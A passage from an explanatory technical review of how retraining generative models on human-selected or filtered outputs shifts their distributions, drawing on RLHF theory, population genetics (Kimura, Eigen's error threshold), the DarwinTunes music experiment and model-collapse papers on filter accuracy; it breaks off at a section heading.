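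The match with RLHF is surprising because the loop contains no reward model or explicit penalty. Nobody records which pictures users rejected, and the developer may not know that selection took place. A developer who uses RLHF can stop at a chosen value of β, but in the loop the effective penalty keeps falling as long as retraining continues.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses a version of preference training that looks even more like the loop. Each round starts from the latest model, so the penalty only restrains movement away from that model. Mathematically, outputs with equal rewards again keep the same proportions relative to one another.

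All of these results assume a model that can represent any distribution exactly, which real networks cannot do. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows why this matters for preference training with a pass-or-fail reward. As β approaches zero, the ideal solution is the starting model restricted to valid outputs, in their original proportions, as in Theorem 2.1. A network that cannot represent this solution must end up with a different distribution.

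Dymetman's example has three valid outputs, whose ideal shares are 20%, 44% and 36%. One imperfect model comes close to these shares but produces invalid outputs 7% of the time. Another produces invalid outputs only 2% of the time, but it gives the same output 88% of the time. If the penalty is small enough, the second model scores better on the training objective. Dymetman argues that this helps explain why language models trained on automatically checked answers often do better on a first attempt but find fewer correct answers over many attempts.

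Retraining on selected outputs works differently from preference training. The usual way of fitting a model to data heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to anything in the data, which pushes the model to cover all the valid outputs. The equivalence between this retraining loop and RLHF therefore holds for ideal models, but preference training may narrow the outputs of limited models more than the loop does.

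### What reference data change

So far, the training set has contained only selected outputs. Ferbach and colleagues also studied loops in which developers add reference data each round, either human data or samples from the first model. If λ is the number of selected outputs for each reference example, the equation becomes

p(next) = (1/(1 + λ)) · p_ref + (λ/(1 + λ)) · p · H(x).

Suppose half of each training set (λ = 1) consists of reference pictures in the original proportions of 60% photographs, 30% watercolours and 10% woodcuts, and users choose among very many candidates. Woodcuts then rise from 10% to 25%, while photographs settle at 50% and watercolours at 25%. Wei and colleagues derived the general formula for these final proportions. Mean fitness rises from 1.10 to 1.25, whereas without reference data it would reach 2.

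The reward still rises, and Ferbach and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the first model matches the reference data, then in every later round the average of e^r exceeds its starting value by at least

(λ/(1 + λ)³) · ((K − 1)/K) · Var_ref(e^r) / e^(r*),

where Var_ref is the variance in the reference data. The guarantee is modest. In the example it promises a gain of about 0.006, far less than the eventual gain of 0.15.

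They also limited how far the models can move from the reference data. When λ is below 1/(K − 1), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the reference distribution never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

The condition requires selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training set, or less than a quarter with four pictures per choice. If λ is 0.2, selected outputs make up a sixth of the data and the bound is about 0.92. The proof also shows that, with these values, no output can become more than 2.5 times as common as it is in the reference data. The reference pictures alone keep every style at 83% or more of its reference share.

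As K grows, the amount of selected data that the theorem allows shrinks toward zero. But a loop can exceed this limit and still be stable. The example with half reference data exceeds it by a wide margin, yet settles at 50%, 25% and 25%. The reference data don't cancel the effect of selection, since woodcuts are still two and a half times as common as in the original pictures.

### Experiments with simulated users

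Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory by retraining image generators and simpler models on selected outputs. They selected the outputs using rewards from a formula or a classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) rather than human judgments.

The first two experiments used points on a plane instead of pictures. In one, the points formed eight round clusters, each a two-dimensional bell curve. The reward was highest inside a circle of radius 1 around the centre of one cluster and fell with distance outside it. The researchers trained a small generative model on 5,000 real points, then retrained it for several rounds, each time on 5,000 points selected from 10,000 generated points by comparing them in pairs. The model ended up producing points only in the favoured cluster. Its output did not shrink to a single point, because all points within the circle tied for the top reward.

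The other experiment used "two moons", a standard test set of two interlocking crescents. The reward was a classifier's confidence that a point belonged to the first crescent, and the second crescent disappeared from the model's outputs. When the researchers made half of each training set real data, both experiments remained stable, with more points than before in the high-reward areas. Theorem 2.4, the bound on divergence, doesn't quite cover these runs, because when K is 2 it requires less than half of the data to be selected outputs.

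The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and ships. Starting from a generator trained on the 50,000 real training images, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures per round and kept 2,500. The reward was five times the probability that a classifier gave to "airplane". Over ten rounds the average reward rose steadily and the generator converged on airplanes, losing the other nine classes. (In a separate run they rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class, which also skewed the proportions.)

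Precision, which measures quality, went up, but fidelity fell, as the distance between the generated and real sets grew sharply. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this growth mostly to the imbalance between classes. Nearly all the generated images showed airplanes, and the distance levelled off when the share of airplanes stopped rising. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found the same shift towards airplanes and no significant loss of image quality.

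Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users whose tastes moved slightly towards the model's outputs each round. Airplanes' share of the outputs rose from about 10% to more than 95% over 20 rounds. When the users began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. Drifting tastes make the result self-reinforcing, because users come to like whatever the model shows them most.

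The selection equation correctly predicted where the model would end up, but the model got there more slowly than predicted. At the preference strength that Wei and colleagues used, an airplane that the classifier is sure of has about 148 times the fitness of any other picture, so an ideal model would have gone from 10% airplanes to 94% in a single round. The limited supply of pictures is one likely reason for the slower rise. The researchers selected 5,000 of 10,000 candidates, and only about 1,000 of the candidates were airplanes at first. If they used each picture once, airplanes could make up no more than a fifth of the first training set. They also fine-tuned the model only briefly each round, which may have slowed the rise further.

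When real pictures made up 90% of the training data, the ten classes stayed close to equal for all 20 rounds, whichever class the simulated users preferred. The experiment is better evidence for this than the accompanying proof, because at the same preference strength the proof guarantees stability only if selected outputs make up less than one ten-billionth of the data.

An older experiment did use human judges, though not a generative model. In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (2012), MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues created a population of short audio loops that could combine with one another and mutate. Over 2,513 generations, 6,931 people rated how pleasant the loops sounded, and the ratings determined which ones reproduced. The loops quickly became more musical, partly because pleasing chords and rhythms evolved. Mutation and recombination gave listeners a supply of new sounds to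 choose from, which the selection equation lacks. Later the improvement slowed, and MacCallum and colleagues traced most of the slowdown to loops passing on their qualities to their offspring less reliably.

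## When is selection too weak to hold back chance and copying errors?

The selection equation assumes that batches are large enough for chance to average out and that models reproduce the selected outputs accurately. But batches are finite, so an output that users prefer can still disappear by chance. Models also make copying errors, which selection must remove as fast as they arise. Population geneticists have calculated how strong selection needs to be in each case.

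### Most favoured forms die out while they are rare

In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula for the chance that a favoured variant takes over a population instead of dying out. For the training loop, let N be the number of outputs in each training set. One kind of output has a fitness of 1 + s, where s is its advantage, and everything else has a fitness of 1. If that kind starts with a share p and each batch replaces the last, its chance of taking over is about

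(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

Suppose a batch of 1,000 butterfly pictures contains one woodcut, so p is 1/1,000, and woodcuts have a 1% advantage. The formula gives woodcuts a 2% chance of taking over, 20 times the 0.1% chance they would have with no advantage. Even with this preference, they disappear 98% of the time.

| Advantage s | N · s (with N = 1,000) | Chance that a single copy takes over |
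|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.23% |
| 1% | 10 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 100 | 18% |

Selection makes little difference when N · s is well below 1, where N is the number of outputs per batch and s is the size of a feature's advantage or disadvantage. With 1,000 outputs per batch, a fault with a 0.01% disadvantage has about a 0.09% chance of spreading to every output, almost the same as a neutral feature. A team that retrains on 5,000 outputs per round can't rely on selection to control any feature whose advantage or disadvantage is much smaller than 0.02%.

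A larger training set helps keep faults from spreading, but it does little for a single good example. The lone woodcut's chance of taking over stays at 2% whether the batch holds a thousand pictures or a billion, because the risk of losing it comes mainly in the first few rounds, when there are hardly any copies. With a 1% advantage, woodcuts in a large batch have a 63% chance of taking over if they start with 50 copies, and a 95% chance if they start with 150.

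Small grids weaken the advantage further. A rare style with 1% more fitness than its rivals gains 0.75% per round when users choose from four pictures and 0.5% when they choose from two, according to the formula for choosing one picture out of K. These smaller gains lower the lone woodcut's chance to about 1.5% and 1%, respectively.

Kimura's formula is meant for small advantages. If woodcuts have twice the fitness of everything else, a direct calculation gives a single woodcut about an 80% chance of establishing the style. Strong preferences can therefore keep rare content from disappearing, provided that somebody sees it.

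### Features that nobody judges

A feature that users ignore, such as the number of legs on a butterfly, drifts as if there were no selection, unless it is connected to something they care about.

Faults are often connected to a trait that users prefer. Suppose half of the woodcuts show butterflies with eight legs instead of six, compared with 5% of the other pictures. If woodcuts start at 10% of all pictures and have twice the fitness of the other styles, they rise to 99% in ten rounds, as calculated earlier. The fault rises with them, from 9.5% of all pictures to about 50%, even though no user preferred eight legs. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, where a variant spreads because it is next to a favoured one on the same chromosome.

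Selection can also remove a good feature because of a bad one. When users reject a blurry picture, they discard its accurately drawn legs too, because they can only select whole pictures.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied very small language models, each trained to reproduce a text inherited from its parent. When selection acted on only part of the text, that part adapted and the rest drifted.

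### Eigen's error threshold

Copying errors set a different limit, which would exist even in an infinitely large population. The chemist Manfred Eigen described it in 1971 while studying molecules that copy themselves.

Take a sequence of L symbols with a fitness of σ, while every other sequence has a fitness of 1. Each symbol has a probability u of being miscopied, independently of the others, so a whole copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L. While the favoured sequence is rare, selection multiplies its share by about σ in each generation, and copying errors then spoil all but a fraction (1 − u)^L of the copies. The sequence persists only if

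σ · (1 − u)^L > 1.

For small error rates, this is approximately

L < ln σ / u.

With an error rate of 0.001 per symbol and twice the fitness of its rivals, the favoured sequence can be up to about 693 symbols long. A longer sequence dies out even though it still has the highest fitness. This is called the error catastrophe, and the error rate at which it begins is the error threshold.

Below the threshold, the share of perfect copies in a population settles at a value given by a formula in Franz and Peliti's *Error threshold in simple landscapes*. For this example, the shares are as follows.

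| Length | Chance that a copy is perfect | Final share of the favoured sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 symbols | 90% | 81% |
| 300 symbols | 74% | 48% |
| 500 symbols | 61% | 21% |
| 700 symbols | 49.6% | 0 |

Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva (2024), in *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics*, derived the same condition from population growth and simulated it. Each organism in their model left two offspring, and any copying error was fatal. With an error rate of 0.01 per symbol, the approximate formula gives a maximum genome length of 69.3 symbols and the exact one gives 68.97. The simulated population with 69-symbol genomes eventually declined, as the exact formula predicts.

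More accurate copying helps much more than stronger selection. Halving the error rate doubles the length that selection can maintain. Raising the advantage σ from twofold to a thousandfold extends that length only about tenfold, from 693 symbols to 6,908, because the limit grows with the logarithm of σ.

When a person picks one output out of K, the choice multiplies a kind's share by at most K. Putting K in place of σ gives a rough ceiling of ln K / u symbols. With an error rate u of 0.001, the ceiling is 693 symbols for a choice between two outputs, 1,386 for four and 4,605 for a hundred. This ceiling is an inference from two separate results, not an established law of model training.

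A simulation supports the prediction for choices between two. In *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, Musso and Feverati (2011) evolved populations of 300 Turing machines, which are very simple abstract computers. The machines scored points for printing the binary digits of π. In each generation the program paired them at random, copied the better machine of each pair twice and deleted the other. Each instruction had three entries that could mutate, so the predicted ceiling was about ln 2 / (3u) active instructions, where u was the mutation rate per entry.

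Over 3,740 runs of 50,000 generations, the best machines seldom exceeded the ceiling. When mutations were frequent and the programs grew quickly, they reached it early and their scores stopped improving. The highest scores came at an intermediate mutation rate of about 0.00036. Lower rates produced too little variety for selection to act on. At the highest rate tested, the ceiling was only about 31 instructions.

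Musso and Feverati's populations were finite, so the best machines would eventually die out even at error rates below the threshold. But the expected time until they die out increases by several orders of magnitude once the error rate falls below the threshold. The threshold is therefore useful for finite training sets too, because it separates error rates at which a good form is lost quickly from those at which it lasts a very long time.

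### What counts as an error

In the simplest version of Eigen's model, a sequence with one error is no better than a random one. That is a fair description of a password or a formal proof in which every step matters, but people tolerate minor flaws in pictures and prose.

Velten and colleagues also considered organisms that survive one error per copy but die from two or more. With twofold selection and an error rate of 0.001, their condition allows about 1,680 symbols instead of 693. Their simplified formula, which is less accurate here, gives about 1,180. This calculation treats every surviving copy as undamaged, so it leaves out damage that builds up over generations.

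A fitness landscape describes how fitness varies from one sequence to another. Franz and Peliti compared a landscape with one favoured sequence to a landscape where each sequence's fitness is random. Both had an abrupt threshold, but the conditions for crossing it differed. Musso and Feverati say only that the sharp transition occurs for at least some landscapes.

If each correct detail makes a picture slightly more popular, a population that loses the perfect version can fall back on versions with one or two flaws, so quality declines gradually instead of collapsing. This seems more realistic for creative work than Eigen's single peak, where only the perfect version has an advantage. A proof checker that rejects any invalid step is closer to the single peak, but different valid proofs can all pass, so some copying errors are harmless.

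### How much information a choice carries

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among K options carries at most log2 K bits, so picking one picture out of four carries at most two bits.

Most clicks carry less information, because people's choices are partly random. In the earlier example, where one picture in four has a reward of 1 and the others 0, the user picks the best one about 48% of the time. If the best picture is equally likely to be any of the four, each click gives only about 0.17 bits of information about which one it is.

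If users picked each of the 4.7 million images in JourneyDB from a set of four, their clicks would contain at most two bits per image, or 1.2 megabytes in total, about the size of a single digital photograph. The descriptions users typed probably contribute more human information than their clicks, since even a few words can carry far more than two bits.

In 1961, Kimura also measured natural selection in bits. Raising a variant's share from p to the whole population takes log2(1/p) bits. For woodcuts that start at 10%, this is about 3.3 bits per picture. Choosing one picture from four supplies at most 2 bits, so selection needs at least two rounds.

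The same reasoning is another way to derive the error ceiling. If half of a model's copies are perfect, picking a perfect one takes one bit, and if only a quarter are perfect, it takes two. Choosing among four copies supplies at most two bits, so it can't sustain a sequence when fewer than a quarter of the copies are perfect. This is the condition L < ln K / u for K = 4.

Recombination can raise the limit. In a 2003 textbook, the physicist David MacKay modeled a population in which the fitter half reproduces in each generation. With mutation alone, it gains at most about one bit per generation. If parents exchange genes, the gain can be on the order of the square root of the number of genes, because good variants from different parents can combine in one offspring. MacKay's calculation assumes that each gene contributes to fitness independently, an assumption that failed in an experiment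 where people bred music.

### Listeners who bred music

The experiment, MacCallum and colleagues' DarwinTunes, evolved a population of 100 audio loops, each eight seconds long. Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) describes the procedure. Listeners rated the loops in batches of 20, on a five-point scale from "I can't stand ..." to "I love it!". The program then paired the ten best loops in the batch and mixed their musical elements to make 20 new ones, which replaced the batch. It also added random mutations.

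Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) reports that the researchers started with sounds built from sine waves because real instruments might have swayed the ratings. They fixed some conventions in advance, including four beats to the bar and the Western twelve-tone scale. In total, listeners gave 85,533 ratings to 50,480 loops, or about 1.7 ratings per loop. A loop's survival therefore often depended on one or two people, which made selection noisy.

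The researchers measured progress by having volunteers rate loops without knowing which generation each came from. Average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*. Two measurable traits, chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, levelled off at around the same time.

One possible explanation was that the loops had become as good as they could get. The researchers estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity listeners would like best, and found that the loops had stopped short of it. They then used the Price equation, which divides the change between generations into two parts:

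change in average appeal = (parents' average − average of all loops) + (offspring's average − parents' average).

The first part is the gain from selection and the second is the loss or gain in transmission. For example, if all the loops average 3.0 points and the selected parents average 3.4, selection contributes 0.4. If the offspring then average 3.0, that whole gain is lost in transmission. MacCallum and colleagues used this split to trace most of the slowdown to transmission, as offspring had become too different from their parents.

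A likely reason, MacCallum told New Atlas, is that random mixing broke up good combinations of melody, bassline and rhythm as the tunes became more complex. An offspring might inherit two basslines, or two tunes and no bassline. Another possibility is that pleasing music is more sensitive to mutations than noise.

The DarwinTunes plateau looks like that of Musso and Feverati's machines, which also stopped improving as they became more complex. In both experiments half of the candidates reproduced, so even the best could at most double their contribution to the next generation. The loops' appeal stopped rising but did not collapse, so DarwinTunes is not an example of error catastrophe. It shows that consistent human selection can stop producing improvements while more are still possible, and that more ratings alone might not have fixed this.

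Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, objected that DarwinTunes exaggerated the role of selection. Its mutations were random, whereas people who pass on songs or stories alter them in particular directions. In experiments they cited, participants learned an artificial language from one another in a chain. Nobody selected the better versions, yet the languages acquired basic properties of real ones because of the way people learn. The objection applies at least as strongly to generative models, which also change what they learn in systematic ways.

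### Models do more than copy

*Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina, 2026) presents the mathematics of replication as applying to any system with heredity, variation and selection. Generative models fit this description only loosely, because they learn patterns shared by many outputs instead of copying outputs one at a time. A model can learn a word's spelling from thousands of texts, so a misspelling in one of them need not affect its later outputs.

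Whether errors build up depends on how the model generalises. Suppose a model misspells a word once in every thousand uses. If each new model reproduces the frequencies it sees and adds mistakes at the same rate, about 9.5% of uses will be wrong after 100 generations. If each model also sharpens the distribution by raising the ratio of correct to incorrect spellings to the power of 1.1, the error rate settles near 0.2%.

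However, the same amount of sharpening would also nearly eliminate woodcuts within ten generations, as calculated earlier. Sharpening removes whatever is rare, whether misspellings or woodcuts, so woodcuts survive only if human selection favours them strongly enough to compensate.

A model can also make the same mistake in every output. If it draws eight legs on every butterfly, all four pictures in a grid have the fault, so choosing among them can't remove it. Eigen's formula would underestimate this problem because it assumes that errors occur at random and leave some copies intact.

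Errors that cluster within an output have the opposite effect. If one symbol in a thousand is wrong on average but the mistakes come in runs of four, there is an average of one run per 4,000 symbols. More copies then have no errors, so the twofold-selection limit rises from about 693 symbols to about 2,770.

Hintze's experiment contains examples of such runs. It comes closer than any other to directly measuring copying errors in language models that reproduce. The inherited text, or genome, was a 1,791-byte computer program that trained a new model with about 1.2 million parameters to write out the same program. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 genomes from each model. Of these 60 copies, 43 were perfect. The other 17 had fatal errors, since nearly any change breaks a program. In one copy, the filename "offspring.model" had become "ox.tering.model", with four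 wrong bytes in a row. A language model predicts each symbol from those before it, so one mistake can lead to the next.

About 72% of copies were perfect, so a model needs only 1.4 offspring on average to replace itself with a perfect copy. Eigen's condition gives a rough limit of 16,000 bytes for the genome, nine times its actual length, if each model has 20 offspring and the error rate per byte stays the same. Longer programs might be harder to memorise, which would lower the limit.

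The models did not repair their errors. Hintze then extended the same program with 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the code. In one copy the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of that model's offspring inherited the change. This is expected of a model trained on a single text, because it has no other examples to show that the word is wrong. Models trained on many texts may behave differently.

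The outcomes were worse when Hintze used the models' weights (their internal numbers) as the genome and let mutations accumulate there. Some populations deteriorated until they could no longer reproduce, while others stopped changing or adapted a little and then stalled. Hintze also trained a new model on samples from a larger pre-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters. The new model learned the short genome almost exactly but acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Models can therefore retain text they practise word for word while their broader abilities decline.

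None of these tests had people choose outputs for their quality, as they do on Midjourney. Nobody appears to have measured Eigen's threshold in a generative model trained on human-selected outputs, and Gilestro's detailed table of parallels between genetics and model training does not include it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a different threshold for models that improve themselves, which concerns whether a system can form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself.

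A direct test would keep selection fixed and raise the error rate in steps, for instance by sampling the model's outputs more randomly. If there is a threshold, a feature that users reward should disappear abruptly at some error rate instead of becoming gradually less common. The judges would also need to recognise the feature reliably, because selection can fail when they make too many mistakes, even if copying is accurate.

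## How accurate must a filter be?

Any real filter rejects some good outputs and accepts some bad ones. The number of these mistakes it can make before training on its choices does harm depends on whether outputs are simply right or wrong, like the solution to an equation, or can be slightly off, like the proportions of a drawing.

### Right and wrong answers

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, describe right-or-wrong answers with three numbers. The generator gives a wrong answer with probability p. The filter keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Out of 1,000 answers, 1,000 · (1 − p) · φ right ones and 1,000 · p · ψ wrong ones therefore reach the next training set. The right ones are in the majority if (1 − p) · φ is larger than p · ψ, which is the same as

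p < p*, where p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues proved that this majority determines the new model's accuracy when the questions have two possible answers and the training data are unlimited. The new model is as accurate as any model could be if p is below p*, but its accuracy falls to zero if p is above p*. With only two possible answers, a wrong answer is always the opposite of the right one, so a model trained mostly on wrong answers learns to give that opposite.

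| Filter | Right answers kept (φ) | Wrong answers kept (ψ) | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 90% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Fairly accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Equally accurate but very strict | 9% | 1% | 0.90 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Only the ratio of ψ to φ matters. A filter can throw away most of the good answers and still work if it throws away an even larger share of the bad ones and the generator can produce enough data.

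Some automatic filters do very well by this standard. *VisionFoundry* (2026) describes a system that generates images to teach AI models visual perception. In an audit of 140 candidates, the verifier kept 99 of the 109 correct ones and only 1 of the 31 incorrect ones, which gives a p* of about 0.97. If the task were a yes-or-no question, the filter would be accurate enough for a generator that was wrong 96% of the time.

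The same number, p*, can also describe human choices. In the earlier grid of four pictures, users picked the best one about 48% of the time and each of the others about 17%, which corresponds to a p* of 0.73. Even fairly random choices are better than no filter, as long as people tend to prefer correct outputs.

A weak filter can achieve more over several rounds than its p* suggests. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by φ/ψ, as in the selection equation with φ and ψ as fitness values. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right and the filter is twice as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. The ratio rises from 1:4 to 1:2, 1:1 and then 2:1, so most answers are right after three rounds. Copying errors reduce the gain in each round, and if they outweigh it, the model is past Eigen's error threshold.

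This calculation assumes that each model reproduces the proportions in its training data. A model that always gives the most common answer would make the wrong majority permanent after the first round. The calculation also assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent from one round to the next. If a particular wrong answer gets past the filter every time, it survives as often as a right answer, and more rounds won't remove it.

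### The eigenvalue experiment

Feng and colleagues tested p* on a problem whose answers are easy to check. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, and ordinary software can calculate them accurately. After training on 200,000 examples, the transformer's answers were within 1% of the correct values about 20% of the time.

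The researchers then had this generator answer millions of new problems and trained new models from scratch on its answers. Their filters kept every right answer and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones, so the researchers could set p* anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

Without a filter, a model trained on 10 million generated answers did worse than the generator, even though it had seen 50 times as many examples. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new models overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, where the filter let through about 54% of the wrong answers.

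Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as their theory predicts. The match is loose, because the generator's accuracy was 20% and its error rate was therefore 80%. At the break-even point, only about a third of the training answers were right. That may have been enough because a set of eigenvalues can be wrong in countless ways, so the wrong answers were spread over many values. In a yes-or-no task, they would all have reinforced the same mistake.

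The benefit also depended on which model the researchers trained. In a version with a 2% tolerance, they used a million examples selected from the generator's 50 most probable answers to each problem. A new model trained on these examples reached 84% accuracy, while further training on them raised the generator's accuracy only from 66% to 74%. A loop that keeps fine-tuning the same model may therefore gain less from a good filter than one that trains a new model each time.

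When the filter is weak, training on more data can produce a worse model. In simulations with two possible answers, Feng and colleagues found that a model trained on about 10,000 filtered examples could do better than one trained on many more. Random errors average out in a larger dataset, but the model probably also learns the filter's consistent mistakes more precisely.

### A better writer can be a worse judge

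Feng and colleagues tested open-ended text using news summaries. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They measured quality by ROUGE-1, a score based on how many words a generated summary shares with the professional one.

They compared three ways of choosing summaries for the next round of training:

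- Keeping the ones with the highest ROUGE-1 scores worked best. A model trained on the top eighth even outscored a model trained on all the human summaries, though it helped that the researchers used the same score for selection and testing.
- Keeping the ones that Llama-2 itself rated most probable produced a model better than the generator.
- Keeping the ones that the newer Llama-3 rated most probable was about as good as choosing at random.

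The last result is surprising because the researchers had fine-tuned Llama-3 to write better summaries than Llama-2. But writing good summaries is a different skill from ranking another model's, and Llama-3's probabilities were a poor guide to which of Llama-2's summaries were good. The measured p* values, adapted to a score that varies by degree, correctly predicted which filters would work.

A developer can therefore estimate p* before any training, but only with a sample of outputs whose quality is already known. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting generated text in training data, notes that remedies for collapse assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the data or has correct labels. Someone who collects text from the web may meet none of these conditions.

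### A filter that is slightly off

When quality varies by degree, a judge can be consistently wrong in one direction. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models this with a verifier that has a centre, which is its idea of a typical output, and accepts anything within a certain tolerance of it. The verifier answers only yes or no, so the generator never learns the centre directly.

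Their main theorems are about fitting a line to data in many dimensions, but a one-dimensional version in their appendix shows the mechanism. Suppose the real butterflies of some species have an average wingspan of 50 mm, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5 mm. A model trained on six photographs estimates the average at 48 mm. The verifier accepts any generated butterfly whose wingspan is within 5 mm of the verifier's centre. Each new model learns the average wingspan of the accepted pictures and generates the next batch around it, with the same spread as before. If the batches are very large, the average changes as follows.

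| Verifier's centre | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm (unbiased) | 48.0 | 49.4 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 51 mm (mildly biased) | 48.0 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 51 |
| 54 mm (strongly biased) | 48.0 | 52.4 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 54 |

The average always ends up at the verifier's centre. If the verifier is unbiased, the average ends up at the truth. If it is mildly biased, the model is almost exactly right after one round and then gets worse, though it still ends closer to the truth than it started. If the verifier is strongly biased, filtering leaves the model further from the truth than the six photographs did. Yi and colleagues consider the mildly biased case the most relevant in practice, because no real verifier is perfect.

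A filter's strictness affects how fast the average output moves toward the verifier's centre, but not where it ends up. With a tolerance of one standard deviation, each round leaves at most 29% of the distance to the centre. Doubling the tolerance raises this limit to 77%. Sampling noise keeps the average fluctuating around the centre unless the batches grow over time.

The filter must also have both an upper and a lower limit. Yi and colleagues proved that with only an upper limit, the average falls without bound. For example, if a verifier rejected butterflies wider than 56 mm but none for being too narrow, the wingspans would keep shrinking. Preferences such as "the brighter, the better" are also one-sided.

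### Less variance, more bias

A filter that only accepts or rejects outputs can still help because it reduces variance. An estimate from a few real pictures varies a lot from one sample to another, and filtering pulls every estimate towards the same centre. If that centre is wrong, the filter also adds bias, an error in the same direction every time.

For one round with a very large batch, Yi and colleagues' formula gives an average squared error of about

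σ² · (m₁² + m₂² / n₀),

leaving out a small cross term. Here σ is the standard deviation, n₀ is the number of real examples behind the first model, and m₁ is how far the filter would shift a perfect model, measured in standard deviations. The variance of the accepted outputs is m₂ times what it was before filtering. Without a filter, the error is σ²/n₀.

With the unbiased verifier in the example, m₁ is zero and m₂ is 0.29, so one round removes more than 90% of the squared error. With the verifier centred on 51 mm, m₁ is 0.14, and filtering helps only if the first model was trained on fewer than about 45 real pictures. If it was trained on 100, filtering would roughly double its squared error. The same filter can improve a poor model and damage a good one, so p* alone is not enough to judge how useful a filter is.

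### Digits and summaries over many rounds

Yi and colleagues ran their loop on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 of them, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered images. The verifier was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, they kept the 10% of images of each digit that it rated most realistic. Selecting separately for each digit stopped the easy digits from crowding out the rest.

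The researchers scored the results by FID, a common measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. With a verifier trained on all 60,000 real images, the generator reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on those images. Without a filter, the digits degraded severely. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued earlier or even declined.

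The generator was trained on only 500 real digits, but the verifier was trained on up to 60,000, so most of the improvement came from human data that reached the generator through the verifier's selections. When Yi and colleagues started with a generator trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but brought no improvement, because the verifier had no information that the generator lacked.

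Yi and colleagues also estimated how well the models accounted for real digits outside their training data. This score, where lower is better, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for the model trained on all the real images. Meanwhile, the FID kept improving and the digits looked sharper. The verifier filtered digits by whether each one looked real, and it rejected hard-to-draw varieties more often.

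A verifier that tries to detect machine-generated text also becomes less useful as the generator improves. In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) calculated how such a verifier changes the share of human data. If 10% of texts are human and the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of these and wrongly passes 20% of the generated ones, the human share rises to 33%. But suppose the model's distribution is so close to the human one that the probabilities they give to any set of texts differ by at most 0.1. Any verifier that rejects only 10% of human texts must then pass at least 80% of the generated ones, so the human share rises to at most about 11%.

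Yi and colleagues also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with SmolLM2, a small open language model. In each round, the model summarised the training articles, and they retrained it on the top eighth of its summaries by ROUGE-1 score. Its scores on new articles rose at first and then levelled off. Without filtering, they fluctuated around the starting level.

The filter in that experiment compared every generated summary with one written by a person, so it relied on human answers for the whole training set. The result shows that selection alone can bring human information into the training loop, but not that it can replace human writing, since a developer with those human summaries could have trained on them directly. The model trained without the filter did not collapse, so the filter improved performance rather than preventing collapse.

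### Why one theory has a threshold and the other does not

Feng and colleagues found an abrupt switch from perfect accuracy to none, while Yi and colleagues found that error changes smoothly with the verifier's bias. The results are compatible because the two groups gave the model different tasks.

In a yes-or-no task with unlimited data, the model learns whichever answer is more common in its training examples. Raising the share of right answers from 49% to 51% therefore switches the model from the wrong answer to the right one, and raising it further to 99% makes no difference. When a model estimates a quantity such as wingspan, every accepted example shifts the average a little, so a slightly worse filter produces a slightly worse estimate.

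The theories also describe different mistakes. Feng and colleagues summarise a filter by how often it errs, while Yi and colleagues describe the direction in which it errs. A generator of pictures or prose probably has both problems. In a picture of a butterfly, for example, whether it has six legs is a yes-or-no matter, while the length of its wings is a matter of degree.

Finite data also make the threshold less sharp. In the eigenvalue experiment, accuracy rose steadily with p* instead of jumping at one value. A developer is therefore unlikely to see a sudden change, and may find it hard to tell a filter that is slightly too weak from one that is barely good enough.

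### The cost of strictness

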